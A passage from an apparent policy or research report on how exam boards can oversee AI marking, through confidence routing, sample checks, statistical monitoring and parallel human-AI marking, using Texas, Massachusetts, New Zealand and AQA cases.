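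Their detailed results are less impressive. On data mining answers, the accepted marks reached a QWK of 0.88 at 35% coverage, but that was only about 46 of the 131 test answers. On engineering answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 increased the QWK from 0.67 to 0.84 but cut coverage from 90% to 45%. On school science answers, the QWK never reached 0.80. The coverage range of 35% to 65% was also partly the researchers' choice, because they looked for thresholds that would produce it. No teacher took part in the trial, and the researchers used existing marks in place of teachers' corrections.

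In Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, routing depends on the candidate's other answers. The researchers used GPT-5 to mark 342 handwritten university exams. They then estimated each student's ability and each marking criterion's difficulty from the AI's marks, and calculated how likely the student was to meet the criterion:

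Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Risk = |AI score − expected score|

Here *a* describes how sharply the criterion separates strong students from weak ones, and the AI score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose *a* is 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0 and a strong student has an ability of 2. The expected score is 0.88. If the AI gives the student 1, the risk is 0.12 and the mark can stand. If it gives 0, the risk is 0.88 and a person checks the answer.

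In one case, a strong student made a sign error early in a problem. A teaching assistant gave credit for later steps that followed correctly from the mistake, but the AI did not. The low marks were surprising for that student, so the system would have sent them to a person.

Kortemeyer and colleagues measured agreement with R², the share of the variation in the teaching assistants' scores that the AI's scores explain. With no responses sent to people, R² was 0.85. With a risk limit of 0.3, it rose to 0.89 and the system accepted 81% of the AI's marks. To reach 0.95, they had to lower the limit to 0.2 and also send people every answer the AI had marked wrong, which would have left people about 70% of the work to mark. The exam was a hard test for the method because most of the points were for multiple-choice questions and many students skipped some or all of the written ones, leaving little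 information for estimating ability.

The physics study relied on the AI's own confidence labels. In the final olympiad selection, the AI marked 1,898 question parts, and for 1,724 of them it reported high confidence and did not request human review. Accepting all 1,724 marks would have covered 91% of the parts, but 87 of those marks (5%) differed from the official mark by more than a point. The researchers concluded that the flags were useful for deciding what people should look at first, but that examiners should still make the final decision.

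The published figures also make it possible to work out what share of the errors each method would have sent to people:

| Study | Share sent to people | Approximate share of errors it contained |
|---|---|---|
| *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (errors of more than one point) | 9% | 40% |
| Schneider and colleagues | 38% | 63% |
| *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* | 38% | 84% |
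| Cong and colleagues | 40% | 80% |
| Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues (best run at 95% accuracy) | 81% | 95% |

Every method caught more errors than random selection, which would catch them only in proportion to the share of responses sent to people. The results for 9% and 40% are also close to the shares assumed in the million-response example, but most of these systems made far more errors than the 5% in that example. As an AI marker improves, its remaining errors may be the ones that look most like correct marks, and routing may catch a smaller share of them.

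### Errors made with high confidence

The main objection to routing is that nobody sees a wrong mark if the software is confident in it. If 20% of the million responses go to examiners, only 2.5% of the accepted marks are wrong. But a candidate who gives 40 responses will have about 32 marked by AI alone, so if errors are independent, 55% of candidates will have at least one wrong mark that no person has seen. Most of these errors would probably be small, and many would not affect the grade.

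Systematic errors are harder to dismiss, because a model can make them with high confidence every time. When Corsi and colleagues had the models mark 165 assignments five times each, Claude's marks for the same assignment had a standard deviation of only 0.05 out of 100, but its marks on the test assignments were wrong by 7.4 on average. Repeat marking would have made those marks look almost certain. Comparing different models would not have solved the problem either, since they tended to make the same errors.

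An unclear mark scheme can have the same effect. In the physics study, one question offered half a mark for drawing a graph with the correct shape, but the mark scheme did not describe the curves. The AI often gave the half mark for curves that bent the wrong way. After the researchers described the required shape, the AI stopped giving the half mark in the cases they had identified. A higher threshold might not have helped, because the AI was applying the mark scheme as written.

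A board can reduce this risk by sending some types of response to people however confident the AI is. These might include every response given zero, every page with crossed-out work and every answer unlike those used to test the AI. The strict setting in the calculus study sent people the answers that the AI had marked wrong. This protects candidates from losing marks unfairly but doesn't catch marks they should not have received, and paying people to check is expensive when most candidates get a hard question wrong. The board also needs to check some of the confident marks, or it won't know how many are wrong.

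### New questions and changing thresholds

A threshold that works for one set of questions may fail on the next. For example, all the questions in Raikote and colleagues' school science test were new to the system, which at first accepted 70% of its marks. Those marks had a QWK of only 0.44 with the human marks, so the system assigned high confidence to many inaccurate marks. Training on human corrections helped unevenly, with a QWK of 0.76, then 0.41, then 0.72 on later batches.

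This matters for GCSEs and A levels, where the questions are new every session. The different confidence scales of Claude and Gemini suggest that a new version of the AI model could cause the same problem even if the questions didn't change.

The board could set a new threshold for each question after examiners have marked some of the responses. In the million-response example, the fixed effort already includes 500 responses per question that two examiners mark independently. At 80% coverage, the AI's confidence would be above the threshold for 400 of them. If the AI marked 10 of those 400 wrongly, the estimated error rate would be 2.5%, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out an error rate of 5%, but not to distinguish 2.5% from 3%.

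Setting thresholds this way delays the start of automated marking and is less attractive for small subjects. If a question had only 1,000 responses, people would need to mark half of them before routing began. Schneider and colleagues found that accuracy on a small set of answers was often a few percentage points above or below the average, so they proposed a separate check on each exam.

### Different methods for different candidates

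Routing also means an examiner marks some candidates' responses while the AI marks others' responses to the same question. This is unfair if one of them is more generous. Suppose the AI is 0.1 marks more severe than examiners on each response. A candidate loses 3.8 marks if the AI marks 38 of their 40 responses but 2 marks if it marks 20, so moving the grade boundary can't correct both losses.

Human marking has a similar problem, since some examiners are more severe than others. But boards spread each candidate's responses among several examiners, and who gets a severe one is largely a matter of luck. Routing is not random, and it may send people more responses from candidates with untidy handwriting, unusual ideas or a less common writing style. Those candidates could gain or lose from human judgement, depending on whether the human or the AI marks more harshly. To find out, the board would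 have to compare coverage and error rates for different groups of candidates, as well as overall.

Using a candidate's other answers to decide what to check can also disadvantage weak students. Suppose a weak student and a strong one give the same correct answer, and the AI wrongly gives both zero. In the earlier example, the strong student's expected score was 0.88, so a person would check the zero. A student with an ability of −2 would have an expected score of 0.12, so their zero would stand, and they would lose the mark because of how they did on the rest of the exam.

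The method can also hide a bias against a candidate. If the AI gives too few marks to someone's style of writing throughout the exam, it will underestimate their ability, so each low mark will look normal. Sending every zero to a person fixes the problem in the example of the two students, but not a bias that lowers each response's score by one mark out of six.

A board can reduce the unfairness by correcting the AI's average severity before it accepts any marks. This works best when the bias is the same for everyone. It would not work well for the compression in the Cambridge study, because that bias depended on the quality of the work.

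### Routing by closeness to a grade boundary

Boards could also send people the responses where an error is most likely to change a grade. The AI would first mark the whole paper. If the candidate's total was close to a grade boundary, examiners would mark the paper. Otherwise, the AI's marks would stand.

In the earlier example, the AI marker's random errors produced a total error with a standard deviation of 3.2 marks over 40 responses. If the board sent every paper within 6 marks of a boundary to people, a candidate whose true total was just outside that range would have about a 3% chance of an error large enough to put them on the wrong side of the boundary. The chance falls quickly for candidates further away.

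This method can also catch a bias that selecting responses by the AI's confidence would miss. In the example of a marker that took 4 marks from everyone, the grade boundary was 100, so candidates who deserved 100 to 103 lost a grade. The AI would give them 96 to 99, close enough to the boundary for an examiner to mark their papers. The method would fail only where the bias was larger than the range the board had chosen.

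The time saved depends on the number of grades. If an exam has 100 marks, a single pass mark and totals spread evenly across the scale, about 12% of papers fall within 6 marks of the pass mark. After subtracting the usual 6% for fixed effort, the board would save 82% of the time. If grade boundaries are 20 marks apart, 60% of papers fall within 6 marks of a boundary and the saving drops to 34%. If they are 12 marks apart or less, examiners have to mark every paper. The method therefore suits pass-or-fail exams better than GCSEs, which have nine grades.

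AI marking can also help select candidates for a limited number of places. In the first olympiad exam in the physics study, 350 students competed for places in the next stage. The AI's top 50 included 40 of the official top 50, and its top 10 included seven of the official top 10. The AI could rule out many candidates who had no realistic chance, but the researchers concluded that people still had to decide the exact ranking near a cutoff.

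Boards set grade boundaries after marking, so they would have to estimate the boundaries from the AI's totals and use a wider range to allow for later changes. They would also have to accept that some candidates just above a boundary would lose a grade when an examiner marked their paper.

Candidates far from any grade boundary would get the least human attention. If the board sends people the 20% of responses that the AI marked with the least confidence, an examiner will probably read about eight of a typical candidate's 40. If it chooses what to send only by closeness to a boundary, a candidate in the middle of a grade could receive a result without anyone reading any of their paper. Their grade would probably be right, but they might not accept that a person had overseen it. A board could combine the two methods by having examiners mark whole papers near a boundary and only the doubtful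 responses elsewhere, though this would save less time.

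## Checking a sample and monitoring the statistics

Routing leaves most AI marks unchecked by people. A sample check, in which people mark a sample of the responses, can show with little human effort how good those marks are overall, but not whether the mark on any particular unsampled response is right.

### How large a sample the board needs

In the million-response example, the AI marker gets 5% of the marks wrong. The board doesn't know this figure and wants to estimate it from a random sample. For a sample of n responses and an error rate of p, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

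Margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

To estimate an error rate of 5% to within one percentage point, the board needs a sample of about 1,825 responses (1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01²). At two minutes each, marking them takes about 61 hours. An exam with ten million responses would need almost the same number, so sample checks suit large exams. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many responses.

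Suppose a rare fault affects one response in 1,000. The chance that a random sample of n responses contains no case of it is 0.999ⁿ, so a sample needs about 2,995 responses to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. But that sample would also contain about 150 ordinary errors, and the checkers would have to notice that the rare fault had a different cause.

Checking either sample would correct few errors. The 1,825 responses would contain about 91 wrong marks, so correcting them would remove only 0.2% of the original 50,000 errors. The board would save 94% of the hand-marking time, after counting the usual fixed effort, but a candidate who gave 40 responses would have only a 7% chance of a checker reading any of them. In the same example, sending examiners the 20% of responses with the lowest confidence dealt with 30,000 errors.

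### Sampling by question and by type of response

If the million responses come from 60 questions, a random sample of 1,825 includes only about 30 per question, which is too few to detect a small bias. Suppose the AI is 0.1 marks too severe on one question, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 marks. The average error in 30 responses would have a margin of error of about 0.18 marks, so a difference of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. To measure the bias to within 0.05 marks, the board would need to check about 384 responses to that question. Doing this for all 60 questions would take 768 hours.

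A stratified sample helps when some types of response matter more or are marked wrongly more often. The board divides the responses into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. It could group them by question, mark, length of answer or candidate group.

Suppose 50,000 of the million responses are unusual and the AI gets 24% of them wrong, compared with 4% of the rest. A simple random sample of 1,825 would contain only about 91 unusual responses, and the estimated error rate for them would have a margin of error of nearly 9 percentage points. If the board instead sampled 900 from each group, that margin would fall to about 3 points.

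The board must then weight each group by its real size:

Overall error rate = 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24% = 5%

The margin for the overall figure would be about 1.2 points, only slightly wider than before. If the board pooled the 1,800 responses without weighting them, it would get an error rate of 14%. The same mistake is easy to make with any set of responses chosen because they looked doubtful.

### Why the checkers should mark blind

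In blind re-marking, the checker cannot see the AI's mark. Otherwise the AI's mark would anchor the checker's, which would hide part of any bias and make the AI look more accurate than it is.

Human checkers make mistakes too. If an examiner and an AI each get 5% of marks wrong independently, they will disagree on nearly 10% of responses. Texas, which uses AI marking in its state school tests, deals with this by having a second person mark a quarter of the human-marked short answers and all the human-marked essays, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. An expert settles any disagreement on a short answer and any difference of more than one mark on an essay.

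### Deciding when to hold back results

A sample check protects candidates only if a bad result has consequences. The board should therefore decide in advance what result would stop it from releasing marks.

Suppose the exam board checks 400 responses to each question and holds back any question with 30 or more wrong marks. If a question's true error rate is 5%, the board should find about 20 wrong marks, with a 2% chance of finding 30 or more. The chance of holding the question back rises to just under 40% if the true rate is 7%, and to 96% if it is 10%. Across 60 questions with a true rate of 5%, the board should expect to hold back about one by chance. It needs spare examiners and time before results day, or it will be tempted to ignore the rule.

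Texas uses three limits to identify questions on which its AI marker performs poorly:

- Exact agreement between the AI and people is more than 5.25 percentage points below agreement between two people.
- QWK is more than 0.10 below the figure for two people.
- The standardised mean difference is larger than 0.15 in either direction. This is the difference between the average AI mark and the average human mark, divided by the standard deviation of the marks.

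The third limit is meant to catch bias that QWK can miss, but it still allows a fairly large bias. On one third-grade question worth two marks, the AI's marks averaged 0.91 and human markers' averaged 0.81. The standardised difference was 0.13, so the question passed. A bias of that size on each of 40 responses would change a candidate's total by 4 marks.

### Validating an exam with answers people mark anyway

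Routing already produces human marks for the responses the AI found doubtful. Schneider and colleagues proposed using these to check the AI's work on each exam, so that the teacher would have nothing extra to mark. Their method has four steps:

1. On a large set of answers with known marks, measure how often the system would be right about difficult answers if it had to mark them.
2. Have the teacher mark the difficult answers in the new exam.
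3. Measure how often the system would have been right about those answers.
4. If it did at least as well as in the first step, accept its marks for the easy answers.

If the system did worse than usual, the teacher can reject its marks or set a stricter requirement. For example, if it is normally right on 70% of difficult answers but on only 66% in this exam, a teacher who wanted 90% accuracy on the easy answers could ask for 94%.

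The method assumes that a system that is as accurate as usual on difficult answers will also be as accurate as usual on easy ones. Schneider and colleagues tested this on small random sets of answers from their quiz data and found only a weak correlation between accuracy on difficult answers and accuracy on easy ones. They then accepted the system's marks only if it matched its usual accuracy on difficult answers. It did so for half the sets, and the risk of missing the accuracy target was still 50%.

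The method was much better at detecting a severe failure. The researchers simulated one by turning 20% of the system's right marks into wrong ones, and estimated that it would go unnoticed less than 1% of the time. They concluded that finding a small bias would require combining many exams.

Even the result for large faults depends on how the simulation was built. It spoiled easy and difficult answers at the same rate, so the problem was bound to show up in the difficult ones. A real fault might affect only answers the system finds easy. If a mark scheme contains a wrong answer, for example, an AI could confidently reject every candidate who gives the right one, while the responses it was unsure about might look no worse than usual.

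A national exam would have far more doubtful responses than a class test, so chance would matter less. But having more of them would not make them more representative of the confident ones, so the board also has to sample some of the confident marks.

### Watching statistics without reading responses

People can also supervise an AI marker without marking anything. Williamson mentions this as one possible model, in which experts monitor the statistical properties of the marks. They might watch:

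- Mark distributions: the average mark, the spread and the share of responses that get each mark.
- Item difficulty: the average share of the available marks that candidates earn on a question.
- Drift: a gradual change in the marks the AI gives to work of the same standard.
- Group differences: gaps between the marks of different groups of candidates.

With many responses, these statistics are very sensitive to changes that affect everyone. Suppose 16,667 candidates answer a question and their marks have a standard deviation of 1.5. Chance would typically move the average by about 0.01 marks, so a shift of 0.1 would stand out.

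It can be hard to tell what caused a change in the statistics. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, pointed out that roughly 8 in 10 written responses in one Texas English exam got zero in autumn 2023, soon after AI marking began. About a quarter had got zero the previous spring, when people did all the marking. State officials replied that many autumn candidates were retaking a test they had already failed. Both a harsher marker and a weaker group of candidates would produce more zeros, so only human marks for the same responses could separate the two explanations. Human marks are needed for the same reason when the statistics show a gap between groups of candidates.

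Rare faults are very hard to detect from such statistics. If 5% of candidates deserve zero on average, the AI should give about 833 zeros among the 16,667 candidates, and chance would typically move that number up or down by 28. A fault that wrongly gave zero to one candidate in 1,000 would add only 17.

The Duolingo English Test, which many universities accept as evidence of an applicant's English, is highly automated. Software scores the writing and speaking, and staff monitor the statistics for unexpected changes. Candidates take the test throughout the year, so staff can regularly compare new results with earlier ones. GCSEs are harder to monitor this way because nobody knows beforehand how difficult their new questions will be.

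This kind of monitoring is human supervision of the system, but it is hard to call it human review of anyone's mark. Suppose one candidate deserves 5 and another 2, and the AI swaps their marks. The average, the spread and the number of candidates on each mark all stay the same. Someone could study those figures carefully and correctly find nothing wrong with them, even though both candidates have the wrong mark.

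### Texas: random checks alongside routing

Texas combines these methods in a large testing programme, the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Its AI marker is an older kind of system that learns from human-marked answers to each question. The state wanted more written answers in the tests without the cost of marking them all by hand. It hired about 6,000 temporary markers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024, according to The Texas Tribune (2024).

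The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires people to mark at least 25% of responses in the English-language tests. They mark blind, and their mark replaces the AI's. In the reading and writing tests of spring 2024, they marked 28.2% of about 9.7 million responses:

| Why a person marked the response | Responses | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
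| Random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Unusual response or AI mark | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Low AI confidence | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |

The random check is far larger than estimating accuracy requires, but the Texas Education Agency also uses it to train the AI marker. The marker starts with what it learned from earlier trials of the questions. Shortly after the tests finish, the contractor retrains it on some of the randomly chosen responses and has it mark everything again. This deals with the problem that candidates in a live exam may write differently from those in a trial.

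Staff review reports on the AI and human marks every day during the marking period. In the random sample, the AI's marks for short answers matched the final human marks 87.1% of the time on average, while two human markers agreed with each other 84.8% of the time. All the questions met the state's limits overall, but when the agency looked at separate groups, one of the eight two-mark short-answer questions didn't meet them for boys, and one didn't for pupils still learning English.

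The figures also support Schneider and colleagues' finding that low-confidence responses are a poor guide to the rest. On two short-answer questions, the AI's agreement on these responses was 14 and 17 percentage points lower than people's. In the random sample, it was 2.7 points higher than people's on the first question and 4.6 points lower on the second.

The random check misses essays that the software automatically marks as zero, because the agency removes them before it draws the sample. An essay gets an automatic zero if it has fewer than nine words, consists mostly of copied text or is mainly in Spanish, among other reasons. About 10% of essays, or some 320,000, got a zero this way in spring 2024, and the daily reports cannot show how many of them deserved a mark. Most probably did deserve zero, but checking a small random sample of them would be an easy way to find out.

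The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) reports that school districts submitted about 21,600 of more than 3 million reading tests for re-marking, and that 28% of those scores changed. The 28% isn't the AI's error rate, because districts choose tests that they expect to go up, and a review cannot lower a score. But about 70% of the submitted third-grade tests went up, which is a good reason to have people blind-mark a random sample of third-grade responses.

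### Massachusetts: a fault that a teacher found

In 2025 a technical fault led to wrong marks for about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), the state's school tests. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), the state described the effect as one or two students in each of 145 districts. But 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

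A teacher in the city of Lowell, rather than the state's own checks, first raised the alarm. The state sends preliminary results to districts each year so that they can report anything that looks wrong, and in mid-July the teacher noticed some odd marks. One essay had received zero out of seven, and someone who re-marked it gave it six. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that the testing contractor, Cognia, then re-marked the affected essays and examined random batches of others. Cognia had resolved the problem by early August.

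The fault affected about one essay in 536. Kang, a critic appealing to the state in *An open letter about AI grading children's essays*, says that people look at only 10% of the essays. If that is right and the 10% were chosen at random, they should have included about 140 of the faulty essays.

A sample of that size could contain evidence of the fault without anyone noticing. If people and the AI normally disagreed on a quarter of essays, 75,000 checks would produce almost 19,000 disagreements, and another 140 would hardly change the agreement rate. A list of every essay on which the two marks differed by four or more would be much more useful. If the fault arose after people had done their checks, no earlier sample could have found it, so a board should take one last sample from the marks it is about to release.

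### New Zealand: checking near the pass mark

The New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) has used AI since May 2025 to mark a writing test that is part of the country's school literacy requirement. NZQA's *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments* reports that AI and other improvements meant results came out 3.5 to 4.5 weeks sooner in 2025 than in 2024.

NZQA concentrates human marking where an error could change a result. RNZ (2025) reported that before the first AI-marked test, NZQA planned to have people mark the work closest to the pass boundary and to let their marks override the AI's. In the end, 43 people marked 20,128 responses without seeing the AI's marks. These were responses near the boundary and responses the AI had marked with low confidence, perhaps because the writing was repetitive or very short. If one of a student's two pieces met either condition, people marked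 both.

NZQA describes the 20,128 responses as over 36% of the students who took the test. That percentage compares responses with students, so people may have marked a smaller share of all responses.

NZQA switched to a model of its own in May 2026. Dong and Darr (2026), in *NZQA Automated Text Scoring (ATS) review*, compared its marks with blind human marks for 32,406 responses. The AI and human marks matched exactly 79.6% of the time and were within one mark 99.8% of the time, averaged over four criteria, each marked from 0 to 4. Exact agreement was lowest on the criterion for grammar, spelling and punctuation, at 68% to 72% depending on the task. The AI's marks were 0.07 lower on average. The review found no substantial differences in agreement between groups of students.

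These are good results, but Dong and Darr warn that they don't estimate the AI's accuracy across all responses. The 32,406 responses consisted of low-confidence work, work near the expected boundaries and a sample of work with marks of 1 or 4. Because NZQA chose harder cases, the AI may well have done better on the rest, but the only way to find out is to check some of them. Dong and Darr suggest adding a random or stratified sample. They also suggest that NZQA could reconsider how much work near the boundaries people need to mark, since agreement there was high.

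A random sample would also help detect faults like the one in Massachusetts. Without one, a good essay that wrongly received zero would be far from the pass boundary, so a person would see it only if something else about it triggered a check. NZQA has added some checks of this kind, which flag problem texts for possible human marking. It did so after investigating six outliers identified in an earlier review by the New Zealand Council for Educational Research (NZCER, 2026).

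### Must the board re-mark everything after finding an error?

Ofqual has not settled how much human involvement is enough, including what a board must do when it finds a wrong mark in a sample. Requiring the board to re-mark every response, the strictest option, would defeat the purpose of sampling, because a large sample is very likely to contain an error. Even if the AI got only one mark in 1,000 wrong, a sample of 1,825 would have an 84% chance of including at least one wrong mark.

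The opposite answer is to correct the errors in the sample and leave the rest. In the million-response example, the board would correct 91 marks and release the others, knowing that about 50,000 were wrong but not which ones. Candidates in the sample would benefit from a check that others did not get. Exam boards already accept something similar with human marking, but when an examiner fails on the seeds, the board can review that person's earlier work. If an AI has marked every response, the same review would have to cover the whole exam.

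The board's response to a wrong mark should depend on the cause. If the mark is one of the random errors the board expected, and the error rate is within the limit, re-marking everything by hand would bring back the full cost of human marking. The board would do better to use routing to look for more of these errors, or to accept the rate as it accepts disagreement between examiners.

If the error has an identifiable cause, the board can look for other responses with the same cause. A Texas review of short typed answers shows how this can work, although the state's AI engine did not mark those answers. Content experts looked for responses that deserved credit but did not fit the original rules, such as "ferst" for "first". One decision about a spelling can settle the marks of everyone who wrote it. The Texas Tribune reported in 2026 that about 27,200 students gained credit, or 1.7% of the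 more than 1.6 million exams in the review.

The cause is often less clear. If the board finds a good answer marked zero, it could have people re-mark every zero on that question. If 5% of 16,667 responses were marked zero, this would take 28 hours. It would find other answers wrongly given zero, but not those that the same fault had reduced from 5 marks to 3.

If the AI is biased on a whole question, or its error rate is above the limit, the board has to have every response to that question re-marked. Having people mark all 16,667 responses would take 556 hours, which is expensive but much less work than marking the entire exam. The board could instead correct the instructions or retrain the AI and run it again, as Texas does routinely. Re-marking by machine is quick, but it can turn right marks into wrong ones. The board would therefore need to check a new random sample, since it would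 have just tried to fix the faults found in the old one.

Finding no case of the fault in a sample would not prove that it had gone. If people checked 2,995 responses from across the exam and found no case, the board could be 95% confident that the fault affected fewer than one response in 1,000. In an exam with a million responses, that could still leave almost 1,000 wrong marks.

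## Letting people mark first

In full review, routing and sample checks, the AI marks first and people look for its mistakes. A board can also use human judgement from the start, in three main ways. In parallel marking, an examiner and an AI mark each response independently. In grouped marking, software groups similar answers and an examiner marks each group with one decision. In divided marking, an examiner judges some criteria and the AI judges the others.

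### How parallel marking works

Suppose a board sends a response to a second examiner whenever the first examiner and the AI differ by two marks or more. Our candidate's geography paragraph deserves 5 out of 6. If the examiner gives it 3 and the AI gives it 5, a second examiner reads it and will probably correct the mistake. If the examiner and the AI both give it 3, it isn't sent to a second examiner and the mark stays at 3.

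Williamson points out that parallel marking avoids anchoring because neither marker sees the other's mark. The examiner also has no AI mark to approve without reading the paragraph. According to FE News' *New findings from Jisc highlight the benefits of a Collaborative Approach*, colleges and universities in the Jisc pilot found that, in practice, parallel marking helped to keep people involved.

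Parallel marking takes more human time than ordinary marking. The table assumes that the board sends 10% of the million responses to a second examiner and that each reading takes two minutes:

| Arrangement | Human marking time |
|---|---|
| One examiner | 33,333 hours |
| One examiner and an AI, with 10% sent to a second examiner | 36,667 hours |
| Two examiners | 66,667 hours |

Parallel marking takes 38,667 hours, including the usual 2,000 hours of fixed effort. That is 16% more than marking with one examiner but 42% less than marking with two, so it saves time only if the board would otherwise have two people mark everything, which England's boards do not consider feasible.

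The extra hours could still be worthwhile. Suppose the examiner and the AI each get 5% of marks wrong, their errors are independent, and a wrong mark always differs from a right one by enough to trigger a second reading. Exactly one of them is wrong on 95,000 responses (9.5%), close to the 10% in the table. Both are wrong on 2,500, and nobody will notice if they give similar marks. If the second examiner's mark is final and is also wrong 5% of the time, another 4,750 errors remain. The total is 7,250 wrong marks, compared with 50,000 for one examiner working alone.

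### Three uses for the AI's mark

Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, describe three ways to use the two marks. (This is David Williamson, not the Joanna Williamson who wrote Ofqual's working paper.) Suppose the examiner gives the geography paragraph 5 and the AI gives it 4, which is too small a difference to trigger a second reading:

| Variant | How it works | Final mark |
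|---|---|---|
| Quality control | The AI mark only decides whether a second person marks the response | 5 |
| Equal weights | The board averages the two marks | 4.5 |
| Composite | A statistical model weights the two marks, here 70% human and 30% AI | 4.7 |

The GRE has used the first variant for its essays, with only human scores counting towards the result. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. If the human score and the score from e-rater, the automated marker, are close enough, the human score stands. Otherwise a second person reads the essay and the candidate gets the average of the two human scores. If those differ by more than a point, the testers obtain another human score.

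*Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman, 2017) argues for combining the human and machine scores instead. It uses six samples of essays to compare six ways of calculating the result.

The attraction of combining marks is that random errors partly cancel. If the two markers' errors have the same standard deviation, s, and a correlation of ρ with each other, then:

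Standard deviation of the average's error = s × √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

If two markers' errors each have a standard deviation of one mark and are unrelated, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 0.71 marks. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 0.87, so most of the benefit of averaging disappears. When one marker is more accurate, a weighted average that favours that marker can do better than a simple average.

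Averaging also lets the AI's biases into the result. If the AI is 0.1 marks too severe on each of 40 responses, a candidate would lose 2 marks, compared with 4 if the AI marked alone. The effect is worse when AI marks bunch in the middle. In Kay and colleagues' study of bioscience essays, the AI would give about 66 to an essay that a person marked at 50, and about 67 to one marked at 80. The averages would be 58 and 73.5, reducing the gap between the essays from 30 marks to 15.5.

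Quality control keeps such biases out of the mark. E-rater gave essays from mainland China much higher scores on average than human raters did, but its score never counted towards the result under the GRE procedure. A bias can still affect whose work gets a second reading, so Williamson recommends monitoring whether disagreements are more common for some groups of candidates.

### Mistakes that examiners and AI share

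The estimate of 7,250 remaining errors depends on the examiner and the AI making unrelated mistakes. An AI trained on examiners' marks can learn their biases, and even a prompted language model uses the same mark scheme as the examiner. If the scheme lists a wrong answer as correct, both may reject the right one.

Suppose the AI makes the same mistake as the examiner on 40% of the 50,000 responses that the examiner gets wrong. Those 20,000 errors will produce no disagreement. The AI and the examiner will disagree on only 60,000 responses, and the second examiner will get about 3,000 of these wrong, leaving 23,000 errors in total. The disagreement rate has fallen from 9.5% to 6%, which could look like an improvement, but the number of errors left has more than tripled.

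The bunching of AI marks creates a similar problem. Suppose a paragraph deserves 6 and the AI gives it 4. An examiner who correctly gives it 6 will trigger an unnecessary second reading, but if the examiner also gives it 4, the wrong mark will stand. To find out how often this happens, the board could have a second examiner blind-mark a random sample of the responses on which the first examiner and the AI agreed.

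### Checking examiners instead of individual marks

AI marks can also help a board find examiners who need more training. In 2023 Colin Hughes, chief executive of the exam board AQA, said that the board could use AI to "mark markers" almost immediately and that public confidence was the only obstacle, Schools Week reported.

*The role of AI in educational assessment* (Scharaschkin, 2024) describes AQA's early experiments with BERT, an older language model from Google. Software first converted each handwritten answer into text. The researchers then trained the model on some of the marked answers and compared the marks it predicted for others with the examiners' marks. For one answer about how microorganisms break down leaves, the examiner gave 3 marks and the model also predicted 3, with a confidence of 0.921.

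Across the test questions, the model's marks compared with those of senior examiners as follows:

| Marks available | Exact agreement | Within one mark |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or 4 | At least 80% | 100% |
| 6 | At least 65% | At least 80% |

On the shorter questions, the model was never two marks away from the senior examiner, so a two-mark difference between the model and an ordinary examiner would be a good reason to suspect that the examiner had made a mistake. On six-mark questions, the model could be two or more marks away on as many as 20% of responses, so many such differences would be errors by the model. If a second examiner had to read 20% of the million responses, the total marking time would rise to 40,000 hours, not counting any fixed effort.

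AQA planned to test the method on live GCSE and A-level data in summer 2024. Tes (2024) reported that the aim was to find "any aberrancy in the marking of particular individuals", and that the results would not affect anyone's marks. When asked whether it was ethical to leave marks unchanged if the trial cast doubt on them, AQA replied that it didn't yet know whether the method was robust. This was more cautious than Hughes's position a few months earlier.

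Ofqual supports this use of AI in principle. Tes' *Exams* (2024) reports that it saw opportunities for AI to complement human marking but wanted more evidence first. Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework* reports that its chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that AI could detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking.

Pinot de Moira's *Identifying Errant Markers* (2010), written for AQA, used models of marking to compare quality assurance systems. She concluded that checking a sample of an examiner's work does little to make marks more reliable directly, and mainly identifies examiners who need retraining. Double marking by pairs of examiners was more likely than seeding to identify these examiners. An AI could provide a second mark for every response without a second person each time, which helps to explain the appeal of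 letting people mark first.

Suppose an examiner is 0.3 marks too severe and has marked 200 responses, including 10 seeds. If the differences between the examiner's marks and the definitive marks have a standard deviation of 0.7, the average difference over the 10 seeds has a margin of error of about 0.43, which is too wide to reveal the severity. AI marks are less trustworthy than definitive marks, so suppose the differences between the examiner's marks and the AI's have a standard deviation of 1. With 200 responses to compare, the margin of error is still only 0.14, less than half the 0.3 marks to be detected.

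This comparison can work even if the AI is biased. If the AI is 0.2 marks too generous, every examiner will appear 0.2 marks too severe, and the board can look for examiners who differ from their colleagues. This works if the software distributes responses at random, so that no examiner gets an unusual share of the work that the AI marks badly. The board still needs seeds, because the comparison would miss a mistake that all the examiners made. With AQA's early method, the board would have to wait until examiners had marked some answers to each new question.

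### Marking only some scripts in parallel

Schools can save more time by having teachers mark only a selection of scripts. No More Marking's *Double Marker* describes a system the company piloted on mock GCSE English exams with 14 schools in June and July 2026. The AI ranks the scripts by quality, comparing them with each other instead of with a mark scheme, a method called comparative judgement. Teachers then use the exam board's mark scheme to mark a small selection without seeing the AI's results.

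The software uses the teachers' marks to convert the AI's ranking into exam marks and to correct any general harshness or generosity. If a teacher's mark is very different from the AI's, the software flags the script, and a senior marker can overrule the AI. Each teacher marks the equivalent of about six or seven scripts, which is almost 80% less marking for a teacher who would otherwise mark 30.

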